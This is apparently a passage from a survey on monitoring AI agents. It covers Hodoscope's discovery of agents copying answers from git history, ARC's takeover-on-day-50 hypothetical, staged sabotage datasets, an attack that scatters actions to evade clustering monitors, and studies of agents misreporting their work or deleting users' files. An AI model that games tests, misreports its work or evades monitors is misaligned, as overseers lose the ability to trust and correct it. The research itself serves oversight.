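*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses an activation baseline to find compromised agents in groups that work together. The detector averages the activations of normal agents and flags any agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction from that average. It had an F1 score of 0.94 when the agents worked in fixed rounds and 0.93 when they worked independently, while detectors based on who communicates with whom scored 0.72 and 0.38. When agents work in rounds, the detector can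 update its average with every agent it has not flagged, so a compromised agent that it misses slightly changes what counts as normal.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that failed without any attacker, usually by giving up and handing the customer to a person. They built their baseline from just 64 successful runs and scored each run by its most unusual step. These scores distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.55 for a similar baseline built from the text of the runs and 0.64 for transcript length alone. A language model asked whether each run had failed did no better than guessing.

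The advantage shrank, with an AUC of 0.62, on a smaller set that excluded failures with a visible tool error. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the score to choose which runs people review first, since most alerts will be false when failures are rare. Misbehaving also differs from giving up. An agent that fakes a test result may be working competently towards the wrong goal, and this study does not show whether such an agent's activations would stand out.

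### Harmless actions with new reasons

An outcome that occurs for a new reason is often harmless. If the trusted set contains no attempts to steal the diamond, then the first time a clever defence stops a robber, the diamond stays on camera for a new reason. The Alignment Research Center accepts that its method might flag this as readily as it flags tampering.

One reply is that a person can review the flagged case, which may be acceptable if new reasons are rare. Mark Xu argues that with a million trusted samples, the false alarm rate should be around one in a million, provided new cases come from the same source as the samples. Agents regularly receive new tools and tasks, so developers can't assume the source stays the same, and reviewers who read fifty transcripts a week would soon fall behind.

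The Center's more ambitious reply uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. They normally agree because the diamond is there and affects both, and this is still true after a clever defence. A robber who takes the diamond has to deceive each sensor separately, so their agreement then has a different cause. Mark Xu summarises the aim as having the diamond appear on camera for the normal reason but remain in the vault for any reason. In 2022 the Center had mostly set this proposal aside until it had a workable account of explanations.

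Filan raised the opposite worry, that an AI might take a harmful action for the usual reason. If an AI plans every day to behave well until day 50 and then take over, it is still following the same plan on day 50. Mark Xu replied that if training ended on day 40, the explanation for the AI's good behaviour must include that its date check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, so the explanation no longer applies. He conceded that this strict standard would also flag a harmless model the first time it saw a new calendar year.

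### The missing explanations

The full proposal needs precise explanations of large networks, which nobody can produce. Christiano (2026), who is leading the Center again, wrote in the discussion below *Returning to ARC* that the Center could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, a collection of tiny test models, would be "a huge milestone".

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by the former Center researcher David Matolcsi, questions whether a search for explanations would find the right things. A hidden plan to misbehave later may contribute nothing to a model's performance in training. The search would still have to explain that plan, without wasting effort on everything else that contributes nothing. In 2026, a researcher who had since returned to the Center commented that the Center had much clearer answers to most of the post's questions than a year earlier,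 though not necessarily more comforting ones.

The Alignment Research Center now concentrates on a related use of explanations. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes estimating from a model's weights how often the model would fail catastrophically, even if no test has ever produced such a failure. Christiano expects that such an estimator could also give the probability that an investigation of a particular incident would find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise when the model starts trying to take over, although the estimator has no concept of "trying". It would not rise if the model could also deceive the investigators.

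Christiano thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for whatever a network does. He gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical, and about a 10% chance that the Center achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the Center will find out within 6 to 12 months.

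## Finding unlisted misbehaviour by comparing groups of agents

A monitor can overlook misbehaviour because nobody has told it what to look for. *Hodoscope*, by Ziqian Zhong, Shashwat Saxena and Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example from SWE-bench, one of the bug-fixing tests that agents have cheated on with `git log`. An agent ran the command to find the official fix. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 the command and asked whether it was suspicious, the model called it "a routine investigation step". After they explained that some agents look up the answer this way, the model flagged the same command.

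This case involved only one command and one judge, and the first verdict was defensible. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that ran `git log` to investigate a bug in another project, and calls this "a perfectly reasonable strategy" that a human developer would also use. Someone has to discover that a test's history contains the answer before they can add that to a monitor's instructions.

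Hodoscope, the tool the paper is named after, helps people find unlisted misbehaviour by comparing the actions of different groups of agents and showing a reviewer where the groups differ. It needs no labelled examples because it relies on misbehaviour being more common in some groups than in others. For example, a model that has learned to game tests does things that other models don't, and a model that exploits a loophole in one test behaves differently in other tests. Such behaviour can stand out even if it is common within its group.

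### From transcripts to a map

The tool splits each transcript into individual actions and processes them in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason.
2. An embedding model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. A standard technique called t-SNE places the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The tool temporarily duplicates actions from smaller groups so that the largest group doesn't dominate the layout.
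4. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions fill each part of the map, then subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. A reviewer opens the map in a browser, where red marks the areas in which the chosen group is overrepresented, and clicks on points to read the original actions.

The summaries leave out the names of projects, files and functions. For example, a command that displays lines 360 to 380 of a file in Django, a web framework, is summarised as "Read a range of lines from a source file / For inspecting surrounding logic". The same action in a mathematics library gets nearly the same summary, so the two are placed close together. If the names were left in, actions would tend to cluster by project. The researchers tuned the summarising instruction on 19 ordinary actions, none of which involved cheating.

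The density difference for group g at a point p on the map is:

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (the sum of f_h(p) over every other group h) / (K − 1)

Here f_g(p) is the estimated density of group g at p, and K is the number of groups. To estimate the density, the tool places a small bell-shaped bump on each of the group's actions and averages the bumps. The estimate depends on the share of a group's actions near p, not on how many actions the group has.

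Suppose four agents worked on the same tasks, and the map shows a small cluster of commands that read version history. If the cluster covers one unit of area, each agent's density there is roughly the share of its actions inside the cluster.

| Agent | All actions | Actions in the cluster | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60 | 0.060 |
| B | 2,000 | 10 | 0.005 |
| C | 400 | 4 | 0.010 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0.000 |

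For agent A, the average of the other three is (0.005 + 0.010 + 0.000) / 3 = 0.005, so the difference is 0.060 − 0.005 = 0.055 and the cluster appears in red. For agent B, the difference is 0.005 − (0.060 + 0.010 + 0.000) / 3, or about −0.018, and the cluster appears in blue. If all four agents spent 30% of their actions reading source files, the differences in that part of the map would be zero, and the reviewer could skip it.

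Reviewers who prefer a list to a map can have the tool rank each group's actions. It puts the most distinctive action first, then repeatedly adds the action with the highest score:

score = weight × distance to the nearest action already on the list

The weight rises with the density difference. Suppose the first action on agent A's list comes from the version-history cluster. A near neighbour with a weight of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1 scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An action from a less distinctive cluster, with a weight of 0.4 and a distance of 1.5, scores 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, so it goes next. The reviewer therefore sees several kinds of behaviour early instead of sixty versions of one.

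The summaries account for most of the cost, since each action needs its own call to a language model. Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35.

### The flaw in Commit0

Commit0 gives an agent a real software project with most of the code removed and asks it to write the missing parts. The researchers compared the runs of 15 models and found a cluster of version-history commands distinctive of one model, MiniMax-M2.5. When they read a few of these actions, they saw the agent browse the history, find the original code and copy it back. Nobody had reported this flaw in Commit0 before.

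The runs came from OpenHands, an organisation that builds software for coding agents and publishes a ranking of models. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, explains that the fix was to give agents a "shallow clone", a copy of the project without its earlier history. OpenHands then ran the test again:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
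| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

After the fix, MiniMax-M2.5 lost more than half of its score and took nearly four times as long, as one would expect if it had been copying. The evidence about the other four models is weaker. Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test contains 16 projects. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer projects after the fix and each of the others solved two fewer, which could happen by chance between two runs. DeepSeek's model also became faster, although losing a shortcut should have slowed it down.

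### Cheating that others had already reported

The researchers also tested whether Hodoscope would lead them to known forms of cheating. They used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. This time they compared tasks instead of models, using GPT-5's actions on the impossible tasks and on the original, solvable versions. The map showed separate clusters for rewriting the tests, adding code for special cases and storing hidden values to satisfy a particular test. The researchers needed to read only 12 actions to identify all these strategies.

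This comparison made misbehaviour easier for the tool to find, because the researchers knew in advance that the tasks in one group invited cheating. A company looking for unknown misbehaviour will rarely have transcripts already divided this way.

The third test used SWE-bench runs by iQuest-Coder-V1, a model whose developers had first evaluated it in outdated test environments that exposed later fixes. A cluster of `git log` commands distinguished it from four other models, although these made up only 79 of its 4,006 actions. The cluster may reflect the outdated environments as much as the model's own tendencies, but a reviewer would want to know about either.

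### How much reading it saves

To measure the savings, the researchers counted how many actions a reviewer would have to read, in the order the tool suggests, before reaching the first clear case of cheating. They repeated each measurement ten times with a random half of the actions, and tried removing or replacing parts of the tool. These are the average positions of the first case:

| Version | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
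|---|---|---|---|
| Complete tool | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| No comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| No use of density at all | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| No summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Weaker language and embedding models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The complete tool required 6 to 23 times less review than reading in random order. In each test, the text before the first case was less than 5% as long as an average transcript. Random order did fairly well on Commit0 because about 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions there counted as cheating, compared with about 1% of GPT-5's on the impossible tasks.

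Removing the comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, and even there the results without it varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 72. Without the comparison, the method favours actions that are common within the group under review. This was enough on Commit0 and SWE-bench, probably because the version-history commands formed such dense clusters. The evidence for comparing groups, rather than just looking at each group's clusters, therefore comes mainly from ImpossibleBench, where the groups differed by design. Removing the summaries did the most harm on SWE-bench, where the first case dropped from third place to thirty-first.

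The researchers also tried HDBSCAN, a standard clustering method, to find actions that did not fit the other groups' clusters. They used the correct answers to choose its settings, which gave it an advantage, but the first case still ranked 4th, 20th and 87th. On SWE-bench this was much worse than random order. Many actions are unlike anything in the other groups just because they are odd, and HDBSCAN could not distinguish these from a habit that an agent repeats. Hodoscope looks for areas that are both crowded in one group and sparse in the others.

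The measurement may overstate how efficient the tool is in practice, for two reasons. First, the researchers searched only the group they knew to contain cheating. A reviewer who didn't know which of the 15 models on Commit0 to suspect might read the top action from each, and could need to read all 15 to reach MiniMax-M2.5's. Second, the researchers counted cases by a fixed rule, such as any use of `git log` or `git show` on SWE-bench. The figures therefore measure how soon such an action appears, not whether a person would recognise it as cheating. Opus 4.6 had one such action in its input and judged it routine. A person using the map can also see that the other models rarely take that action, which may prompt them to ask why.

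### Teaching an ordinary monitor what the tool found

Once people have found a new kind of misbehaviour, they can tell an ordinary monitor about it. The researchers tried this on ImpossibleBench by adding six actions from the suspicious clusters to a monitor's instructions, with comments explaining why each was cheating. They chose the examples in less than ten minutes. The original instructions were already detailed, and told the monitor never to accept changes to the tests and not to take the agent's justifications at face value.

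| Monitor | AUC without examples | AUC with examples | Recall without examples | Recall with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

The examples raised AUC for the two weaker monitors, barely changed it for GPT-5.4-nano and lowered it for GPT-5.4-mini. Recall, measured at a threshold that flags 5% of honest runs, improved only for GPT-4.1. At that threshold, GPT-4o-mini still caught no cheating runs, and GPT-5.4-mini missed 42% of them, up from 14%. The gains might be smaller on other work, since the examples came from the same benchmark as the test.

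*Hodoscope* suggests that stronger models already recognise the patterns in the examples, so the examples add little and may keep the model focused on those patterns instead of reasoning more broadly. Studies of other tasks support the claim that examples add little. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that examples raised the accuracy of the weaker Claude 3 Haiku by 25 percentage points, but barely changed that of most high-performing models and lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 7 points. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) had models grade the difficulty of texts, and found that one example per grade improved the ranking about five times as much when the model scored directly as when it used its built-in reasoning. Neither study shows that examples narrow a model's attention.

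The examples might also have made honest runs look worse. One of the six is an edit that broadens how a program recognises mock objects (stand-ins used in tests), which out of context looks like ordinary programming. If GPT-5.4-mini started giving similar honest edits higher scores, the threshold would have to rise to keep false alarms at 5%, and more cheating would fall below it. The researchers did not vary the number or choice of examples, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. A developer should compare the monitor's results with and without the examples before adopting them. Another option is a written description, which was enough for Opus 4.6 in the `git log` case. The new behaviour would become another row in the table of rules for version history described earlier.

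A monitor can also make comparisons itself. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, gave language models either one coding transcript or a set of up to ten, and asked them to find reward hacking. The 517 transcripts were synthetic, and human experts had checked them. The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 0.45 on single transcripts and 0.63 when it could compare several. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, 34 percentage points with sets of ten. On single transcripts its flags were always correct, but it missed most of the cheating. The models also identified the type of cheating better when 90% of the set was harmless than when only 25% was. Because the models were told to look for reward hacking, the experiment supports using comparison to judge transcripts but doesn't show that it can discover entirely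 new categories of misbehaviour.

### What group comparison misses

Users must choose at least two groups of actions for *Hodoscope* to compare. According to its documentation, they can group actions by model, task, score or any other recorded property. A company might compare a new model with its predecessor, or runs that passed their tests with runs that failed. If the groups also differ in their tools or assignments, however, much of the map will turn red for harmless reasons. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reduces this problem for chatbots by giving two models the same 1,000 prompts. A language model then lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the method groups recurring differences into hypotheses. Companies can give two agents identical tasks in tests, but rarely in real work.

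Other methods work without a second group. Stein, Brown and colleagues describe Meerkat in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*. It sorts transcripts into clusters and has an agent search them for violations of a written rule. In 464 successful runs on a cybersecurity test called CyBench, it found 16 that involved cheating, about four times as many as earlier audits. Unlike Hodoscope, Meerkat needs a description of what to look for. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automate a method from the social sciences in which researchers label passages, group the labels into themes and continue until new material adds nothing. Their tool found 73% to 91% of the kinds of failure that people had listed for the same transcripts, as well as some they had not listed.

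Misbehaviour that every group shares will not stand out, just as reading source files did not in the example of the four agents. This is a realistic concern because *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) cites reports of the same trick on SWE-Bench Pro, Multi-SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. When *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removed the later history from 300 coding tasks, none of the eight models tested scored higher, and the reported falls ranged from 2 percentage points for Qwen 3.6-flash to 8 for Opus 4.7. The models may therefore have used the history unevenly enough for a comparison to reveal it. A shared instruction could remove that unevenness. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), two Qwen models that were told to inspect the history scored 17 and 21 percentage points higher than when the later history was missing.

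Choosing different groups can help when, for example, every model copies fixes on one test. The reviewer can then compare the models' behaviour on that test with their behaviour on one that has no history to copy from. But if the agents do something wrong in every kind of task, no choice of groups will make it stand out.

A single incident, however serious, is also unlikely to form a visible cluster. Mythos 5's malicious change to a real software project might have been one unusual point among thousands. Splitting transcripts into actions also hides misbehaviour that consists of many individually acceptable steps. Sequences like these led OpenAI to have its monitor read whole runs.

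An agent might try to avoid detection by scattering its actions across the map. Stein and colleagues tested a similar attack on Meerkat by adding text to transcripts of harmful requests so that they no longer clustered together. Meerkat's average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01 on a set of difficult cases. Hodoscope might resist this attack better because it maps summaries instead of the original text, but an agent could still vary its methods enough to change the summaries.

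Hodoscope depends on a language model for its summaries, but people decide whether an action was wrong. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* reports that language-model monitors often accepted an agent's cheating when the agent offered a sophisticated justification. Deshpande and colleagues similarly saw models treat a run as harmless because the user in the transcript had accepted the result.

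The reviewer therefore needs to know the task's purpose, and reviewers may disagree. Copying the original code defeats the purpose of Commit0, but Neubig blames the test's setup rather than MiniMax-M2.5, which "simply found and exploited an available shortcut". Changing the setup can remove the need to judge the agent. Before each test, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* replaces the project's history with a single commit containing the bug.

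## Collecting examples and measuring whether people agree on them

A tool like Hodoscope can lead a reviewer to new kinds of misbehaviour, but to test a monitor, a developer needs a collection of labelled transcripts, including some that show misbehaviour. UK AISI's control team needed such a collection to evaluate its own misalignment classifier. The team names three sources of misbehaviour: ordinary runs, artificial situations that researchers set up to draw it out, and examples that researchers write or stage.

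### Three sources of bad transcripts

The MALT dataset, which METR (2025) compiled mostly from its own tests of what agents can do, includes 103 natural cases of reward hacking. METR found them by investigating odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having a language model classify transcripts. People then checked every case. METR also looked for natural sandbagging and found none.

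This kind of search is much more likely to find agents that cheat openly than agents that cheat without mentioning it and get unremarkable scores. METR therefore warns that the share of bad runs in MALT does not show how common they are. People reviewed only 1,014 of the runs labelled harmless, and METR expects about 6% of the other 8,229, or roughly 490 runs, to have the wrong label. That is nearly five times the number of natural reward hacking cases.

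Users' complaints are another source of natural examples. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and collected 16,118 episodes. In 38% of them the agent broke an explicit constraint, and in 23% it misreported its own work. Over 90% made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. This method misses problems that developers fix without comment or never notice, so it would miss well-hidden sabotage.

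Artificial situations produce examples faster. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them. Two language models acting as judges both labelled 681 of the 1,258 runs as reward hacking. Other behaviour is much harder to draw out. The UK AISI team estimates that getting one example of a model copying out its own weights might take 100 runs, because this happened about 1% of the time in an earlier experiment. Building a believable situation also takes a lot of work.

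Researchers can stage behaviour they have never seen an agent choose. They instruct a model to commit sabotage, record the run and then delete the instruction, so that the agent seems to have acted on its own. Models often reveal that they were instructed, for instance by saying that they will now move on to their "side task". The UK AISI team sometimes had another model rewrite the reasoning to remove such remarks.

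METR did something similar for the 1,505 prompted runs in MALT. It had Claude Sonnet 4 delete any mention of the instruction to misbehave, and edited the honest runs the same way so that signs of editing would not identify the bad ones. Even so, METR says the prompted examples are often obvious and that a real agent might be subtler.

| Source | Realism | Coverage | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
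| Ordinary runs | High, because the agent chose to act this way during real work or a normal test | Only what has already happened | Severe, because people collect only what they can spot |
| Artificial situations | The behaviour is the agent's own, but the situation may be unlike real work | Whatever the situation can provoke | Depends on which temptations the researchers think of |
| Staged examples | Lowest, because no agent chose to misbehave | Anything that researchers can describe | Depends on how the researchers imagine misbehaviour |

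A monitor's measured recall depends heavily on which of these sources supplied the examples. The UK AISI team set its classifier to flag about 0.1% of a mixture meant to resemble ordinary use. At that setting, it caught between 0% and 85% of the bad transcripts, depending on the type, and only 7% of METR's natural reward hacking. These figures are rough because only three flagged transcripts determined the threshold. Still, a single average over all the examples would have depended mostly on the proportions in which the team mixed them.

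### Damaging a good run

Liu and colleagues made the bad runs for TrajAD, the detector of bad procedure, by damaging good runs at one step, a method they call "perturb-and-complete". They usually chose a step in the middle, so that a detector has to consider what came before it. To make the agent fail, they replaced its reasoning with a flawed version or gave a tool the wrong input. To make it inefficient, they inserted a loop or a detour that doesn't change the result. To make it continue when it should stop, they removed a tool it needs or added a message that the task is complete. A language model then wrote the rest of the run, with instructions to stay consistent with the error.

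In the rounding example, they might insert a message that all the tests already pass and have the agent go on editing the file. Because the researchers know which step they damaged, nobody has to search for the mistake afterwards. The method worked on 92% of the good runs. People who checked 500 of the results agreed with the type of error in 96.2% of cases and with its location in 94.5%. However, they were checking existing labels, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at it independently.

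Ning and colleagues used a more laborious method for MisActBench, their test set for computer-use agents. In runs from existing tests, they found only 158 misaligned actions that agents took without an attacker's influence, and only about a sixth of those were harmful. So they had a language model choose a plausible accident from a list of 13 types, such as deleting a file or changing the network settings. A real agent then carried it out, and the researchers inserted the essential actions into a good run and replayed the combined run.

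In one example, a user asks an agent to extract the subtitles from a video. The agent does so, checks the result and then deletes the original video as if tidying up. The researchers replay the run, so the file is actually missing in later steps, whereas TrajAD uses a language model to simulate the consequences. Both methods can produce only the kinds of mistake that someone has listed.

### Agreement beyond chance

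When nobody planted the mistake, people have to label the transcripts, and they may disagree. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 200 transcripts.

| | Second reviewer: bad | Second reviewer: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: bad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 10 | 170 | 180 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

They agree on 180 of the 200, or 90%. But they would often agree even if they labelled at random, because both call most transcripts harmless. Each reviewer labels 10% of the transcripts bad. At those rates, chance alone would make both say "bad" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), for a total of 82%. *Kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers achieved:

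κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A third reviewer who labelled everything harmless without reading it would also agree with the first reviewer 90% of the time, but their kappa would be 0.

Kappa depends on how common each label is. If the two reviewers had agreed on 90 bad transcripts and 90 harmless ones, and disagreed on the other 20, with each reviewer calling 10 of them bad, their agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80. Tang and colleagues argue that kappa can be misleadingly low when one label is much rarer than the other, so they report plain percentages.

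For a monitor, though, the rare label, "bad", is the one that matters. The two reviewers agreed on only 10 of the 30 transcripts that at least one of them called bad. The 90% figure doesn't show this, so a developer should report the full table as well as any summary.

Two related measures, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, appear below. Both work for more than two labellers and use the same scale. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels.

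### Relabelling three video datasets

Video researchers usually test their detectors against a single set of labels. In *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated how much those labels depend on who made them. They compared four independent sets of labels, including the originals, for the anomalous test videos in three datasets. Labellers marked when each anomaly started and ended.

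| | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | MSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Typical spread of start times | 0.50 s | 0.44 s | 0.27 s |
| Typical spread of end times | 5.84 s | 1.50 s | 0.83 s |

The spread is the standard deviation between labellers for the median video. Labellers largely agreed on when an anomaly began but agreed less on when it ended. Some marked only the most striking moments, while others marked the whole event or included its aftermath. They already knew that every video contained an anomaly, so these figures don't measure whether they would have agreed that one was present.

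In a second experiment on that question, the researchers asked a different group to label each of the 950 anomalous videos in UCF-Crime as a type of crime or as normal. The labellers did not know that every video came from the anomalous part of the dataset. They judged at least 30% of the videos originally labelled stealing, shoplifting or burglary to be normal.

The footage often didn't show enough to tell whether a crime had taken place. In one video, a person puts clothes in a bag and walks out of the frame, perhaps to steal them or perhaps to pay. In another, a man takes boxes from a doorway, and nothing shows whether they are his. The researchers accept that these videos show crimes, but say that nobody could tell from the footage alone.

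Agent transcripts have the same gaps. When Tang and colleagues first used a language model to extract episodes from coding sessions, it sometimes attributed faults to the agent based on project files or tool calls that were missing from the log. It also flagged as improper some behaviour that had not bothered the developer. A second pass checked each claim against the quoted evidence and discarded 46% of the records.

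### Why agreement varies between agent studies

Studies of agents and reasoning models report anything from near-perfect agreement to agreement little better than chance. MisActBench is at the high end. In *AURA-Eval*, a test of whether agents notice risks and act safely, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 243 responses. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025), seven computer science students read a model's reasoning about a harmful request and predicted whether its answer would be safe. For *Inter-Agent Influence*, a study of how agents persuade, deceive and threaten one another, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) paid 247 online workers to check an automatic scorer.

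| Study | What people had to decide | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Whether an action was aligned and, if not, in what way it was misaligned | 0.84 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Shang and colleagues | Whether the agent recognised a risk, how it responded and whether its action was safe | 0.742 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| Chan and colleagues | Whether the coming answer would be safe | 0.50 without training examples, 0.29 with them (Fleiss' kappa) |
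| Smith and colleagues | Whether an agent refused its instructions, used persuasion, made a threat or changed its proposal | 0.27 (kappa) |
| Smith and colleagues | Whether the scorer had classified a statement correctly | 0.14 (kappa) |

Much of this variation depends on what people are asked to judge. AURA-Eval's overall figure combines an alpha of 0.759 for whether an action avoided a particular risk with one of 0.512 for how far the agent's reasoning showed it had recognised the risk. The two experts who checked the coding episodes for Tang and colleagues agreed 92% of the time on whether a problem had been resolved, but only 65% of the time on what had caused it.

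Detailed labels also produce more disagreement than broad ones. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three language models sorted transcript passages into types and subtypes of action. All three chose the same type and subtype for 330 of 523 passages, and agreed more often on the type alone. In *BAITBENCH*, two language models judged a narrower question, whether the agent had engaged in reward hacking, and their kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 depending on which model had produced the runs. Both results measure agreement between language models, not between people.

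Unclear wording accounts for some of the low agreement in *Inter-Agent Influence*. The researchers read 48 cases in which workers had rejected the scorer's verdict. The scorer was plainly wrong in 12, but almost all the others resulted from ambiguous instructions. For example, the definition of "manipulation" was narrower than its examples, and the scorer tended to follow the examples while the workers tended to follow the definition.

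Agreement also depends on what researchers remove before labelling. For MisActBench, an experienced annotator first discarded uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen. Of the runs with attacks, the researchers kept only those in which the attack had succeeded. They also instructed labellers to prefer "aligned" if an action could plausibly support the user's task, and to use "ambiguous" sparingly. These choices all make agreement easier. Shang and colleagues refined their instructions over several rounds, but they also deliberately included responses on which their language-model judges had disagreed, which probably made agreement harder.

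People also disagree more when they have to guess at information they cannot see. The MisActBench labellers had the user's task, the full history, and the screen before and after the action. The students saw only the model's reasoning, which often contradicted its final answer. For example, a model might call a request illegal and then fulfil it.

One group of students also received 100 examples with the correct answers. They agreed less than the group without examples, and said they had struggled to find any pattern. Some had relied on superficial features such as the length of the reasoning. With only seven students in two groups, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it suggests that examples are a poor substitute for missing information.

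Kappa also depends on how common each label is, which makes the studies harder to compare. The online workers agreed with each other more often about the scorer's classifications (76%) than about what had happened in the conversations (68%), yet kappa was lower for the classifications. They accepted about four-fifths of the classifications, so they would have agreed often by chance alone, and kappa discounts that agreement. The gap between a kappa of 0.84 in one study and 0.14 in another is therefore not a reliable measure of the difference in the labellers' care.

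### Keeping the disagreement

The usual way to settle a disagreement is a majority vote, but this throws away information. Liu and colleagues suggest keeping each person's labels, calculating the detector's score against each set separately and averaging the results:

average AUC = (AUC against labeller 1 + ... + AUC against labeller R) / R

Suppose three reviewers label four transcripts that a monitor has already scored.

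| Transcript | Monitor's score | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| 2 | 0.7 | Harmless | Bad | Harmless |
| 3 | 0.4 | Bad | Harmless | Harmless |
| 4 | 0.2 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |

By majority vote, only transcript 1 is bad. The monitor gave it the highest score, so the monitor's AUC is a perfect 1.00. Measured against each reviewer's labels separately, the AUC is 0.75 for reviewer A and 1.00 for the other two, an average of about 0.92. From the separate AUCs, the developer can also see that the monitor fits reviewer A's reading of the rules less well, and can ask why.

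On UCF-Crime, averaging changed which detectors ranked highest, even after the researchers excluded the three ambiguous types of crime. GlanceVAD had the highest AUC against the original labels (0.937) but came third on the average (0.906). A drop like this may mean a detector has learned one labeller's habits. Rankings changed much less on the other two datasets, where labellers agreed more.

Averaging reviewers' labels suits cases where the definition allows several reasonable readings. If reviewers disagree because one of them overlooked a rule, the developer should correct the label. If they disagree because a rule is vague, the developer should rewrite it and have the reviewers label the transcripts again.

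Sometimes the most accurate label is "cannot tell". When the UK AISI team reviewed 25 transcripts that its classifier had flagged at a looser threshold, it judged 6 to be intentional misalignment, 5 to be false alarms and 14 to be ambiguous. The classifier's precision would be 24% if all the ambiguous cases were counted as false alarms and 80% if they were all counted as correct. Forcing reviewers to choose between misalignment and false alarm would have produced a single figure in that range and hidden the uncertainty.

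Reviewers might use "cannot tell" to avoid difficult cases, so the form should ask which missing fact would decide the matter. The answer tells the developer what to do next:

| What the agent did | Fact that would decide the label | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a failing test because the company had supposedly dropped the feature | Whether the company dropped it | Ask the product team |
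| Sent customer invoices to an outside accountant | Whether the company gave permission | Find the permission and add it to the definition |
| Overwrote a colleague's commits | Whether the colleague approved | Ask the colleague, and log approvals in future |
| Passed unchecked input to a database function | Whether the agent meant to create a security hole | Leave the question of intent open, and label the outcome instead |

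If the same fact is missing from many transcripts, recording it automatically will probably help more than hiring extra reviewers. Any score that leaves out undecided cases should come with a count of them, since they are likely to be the hardest for the monitor too.

### Why agreement does not prove a label true

People who share the same instructions can make the same mistake. Labellers who all follow the advice to prefer "aligned" will agree about a borderline action whether or not it was harmless. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, one question asked whether an agent had offered to change its proposal at any point. The workers, each working alone, consistently ignored offers made after the other agent had rejected the proposal, although the question made no such exception. Their reading may have been sensible, but they were answering a different question from the one the researchers had asked.

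Labellers can also agree because they all lack the same fact. If four people watch the man taking boxes from the doorway and all call it normal, they are all wrong if he was stealing them. Language models that act as judges may miss the same things because their training was similar, so a high kappa between two of them is weaker evidence that their labels are correct than the same kappa between people with different knowledge.

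Chan and colleagues could compare agreement with accuracy because the model later answered each request and an automatic evaluator judged whether the answer was safe. Students without training examples agreed with one another much more than students with them, but were only slightly more accurate (78% versus 76%).

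## Checking that a test score reflects behaviour and not its setting

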